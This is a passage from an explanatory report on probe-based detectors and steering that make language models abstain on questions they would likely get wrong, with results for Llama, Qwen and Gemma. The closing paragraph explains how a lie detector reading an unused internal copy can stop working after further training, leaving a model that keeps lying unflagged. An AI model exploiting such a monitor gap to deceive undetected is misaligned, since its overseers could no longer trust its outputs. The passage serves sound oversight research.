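Developers can also use a detector to decide when to apply a separate method of control. Sadeghi and Becker asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma 4,000 trivia questions and steered them towards answering "I don't know". They distinguished uncertain errors, which a model seldom repeated when asked again, from confident errors, which it repeated almost every time. Steering turned 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, but only 5%, 4% and 2% of confident errors. It also made the models abstain on 7%, 3% and 1% of the questions they had answered correctly.

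The researchers then steered only on questions that a probe had flagged as ones the model probably couldn't answer. At the same cost in correct answers, this turned more uncertain errors into abstentions than steering on every question did:

| Model | Steering on every question | Steering only on flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 points | 29 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12 points | 25 points |
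| Gemma 3 12B | 15 points | 17 points |

The improvement is large only in Qwen. The probe-based gate met the researchers' preset standard in Qwen, and a gate based on how uncertain the model was about the first token of its answer met it in Llama. Each failed in the other model, and both failed in Gemma. Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities may therefore not need a probe for this.

A probe can still be worth using if it works before the model has written anything. Roy and colleagues point out that a system using their probes could send a doubtful question to a person or a search engine instead of generating an answer and then discarding it. Their probes are too weak to do this reliably, with AUROCs before generation of 0.66 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Sadeghi and Becker's probe also flagged confident errors 21 to 32 percentage points less often than uncertain ones.

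A detector that reads an unused copy may also stop working after further training. Since the model's performance doesn't depend on $b$, training could change what $b$ represents without making the model any worse at its tasks. The model could then go on lying because of $a$ without the detector flagging it. An overseer who relies on such a detector should therefore retest it on newly labelled cases whenever the model is trained further.
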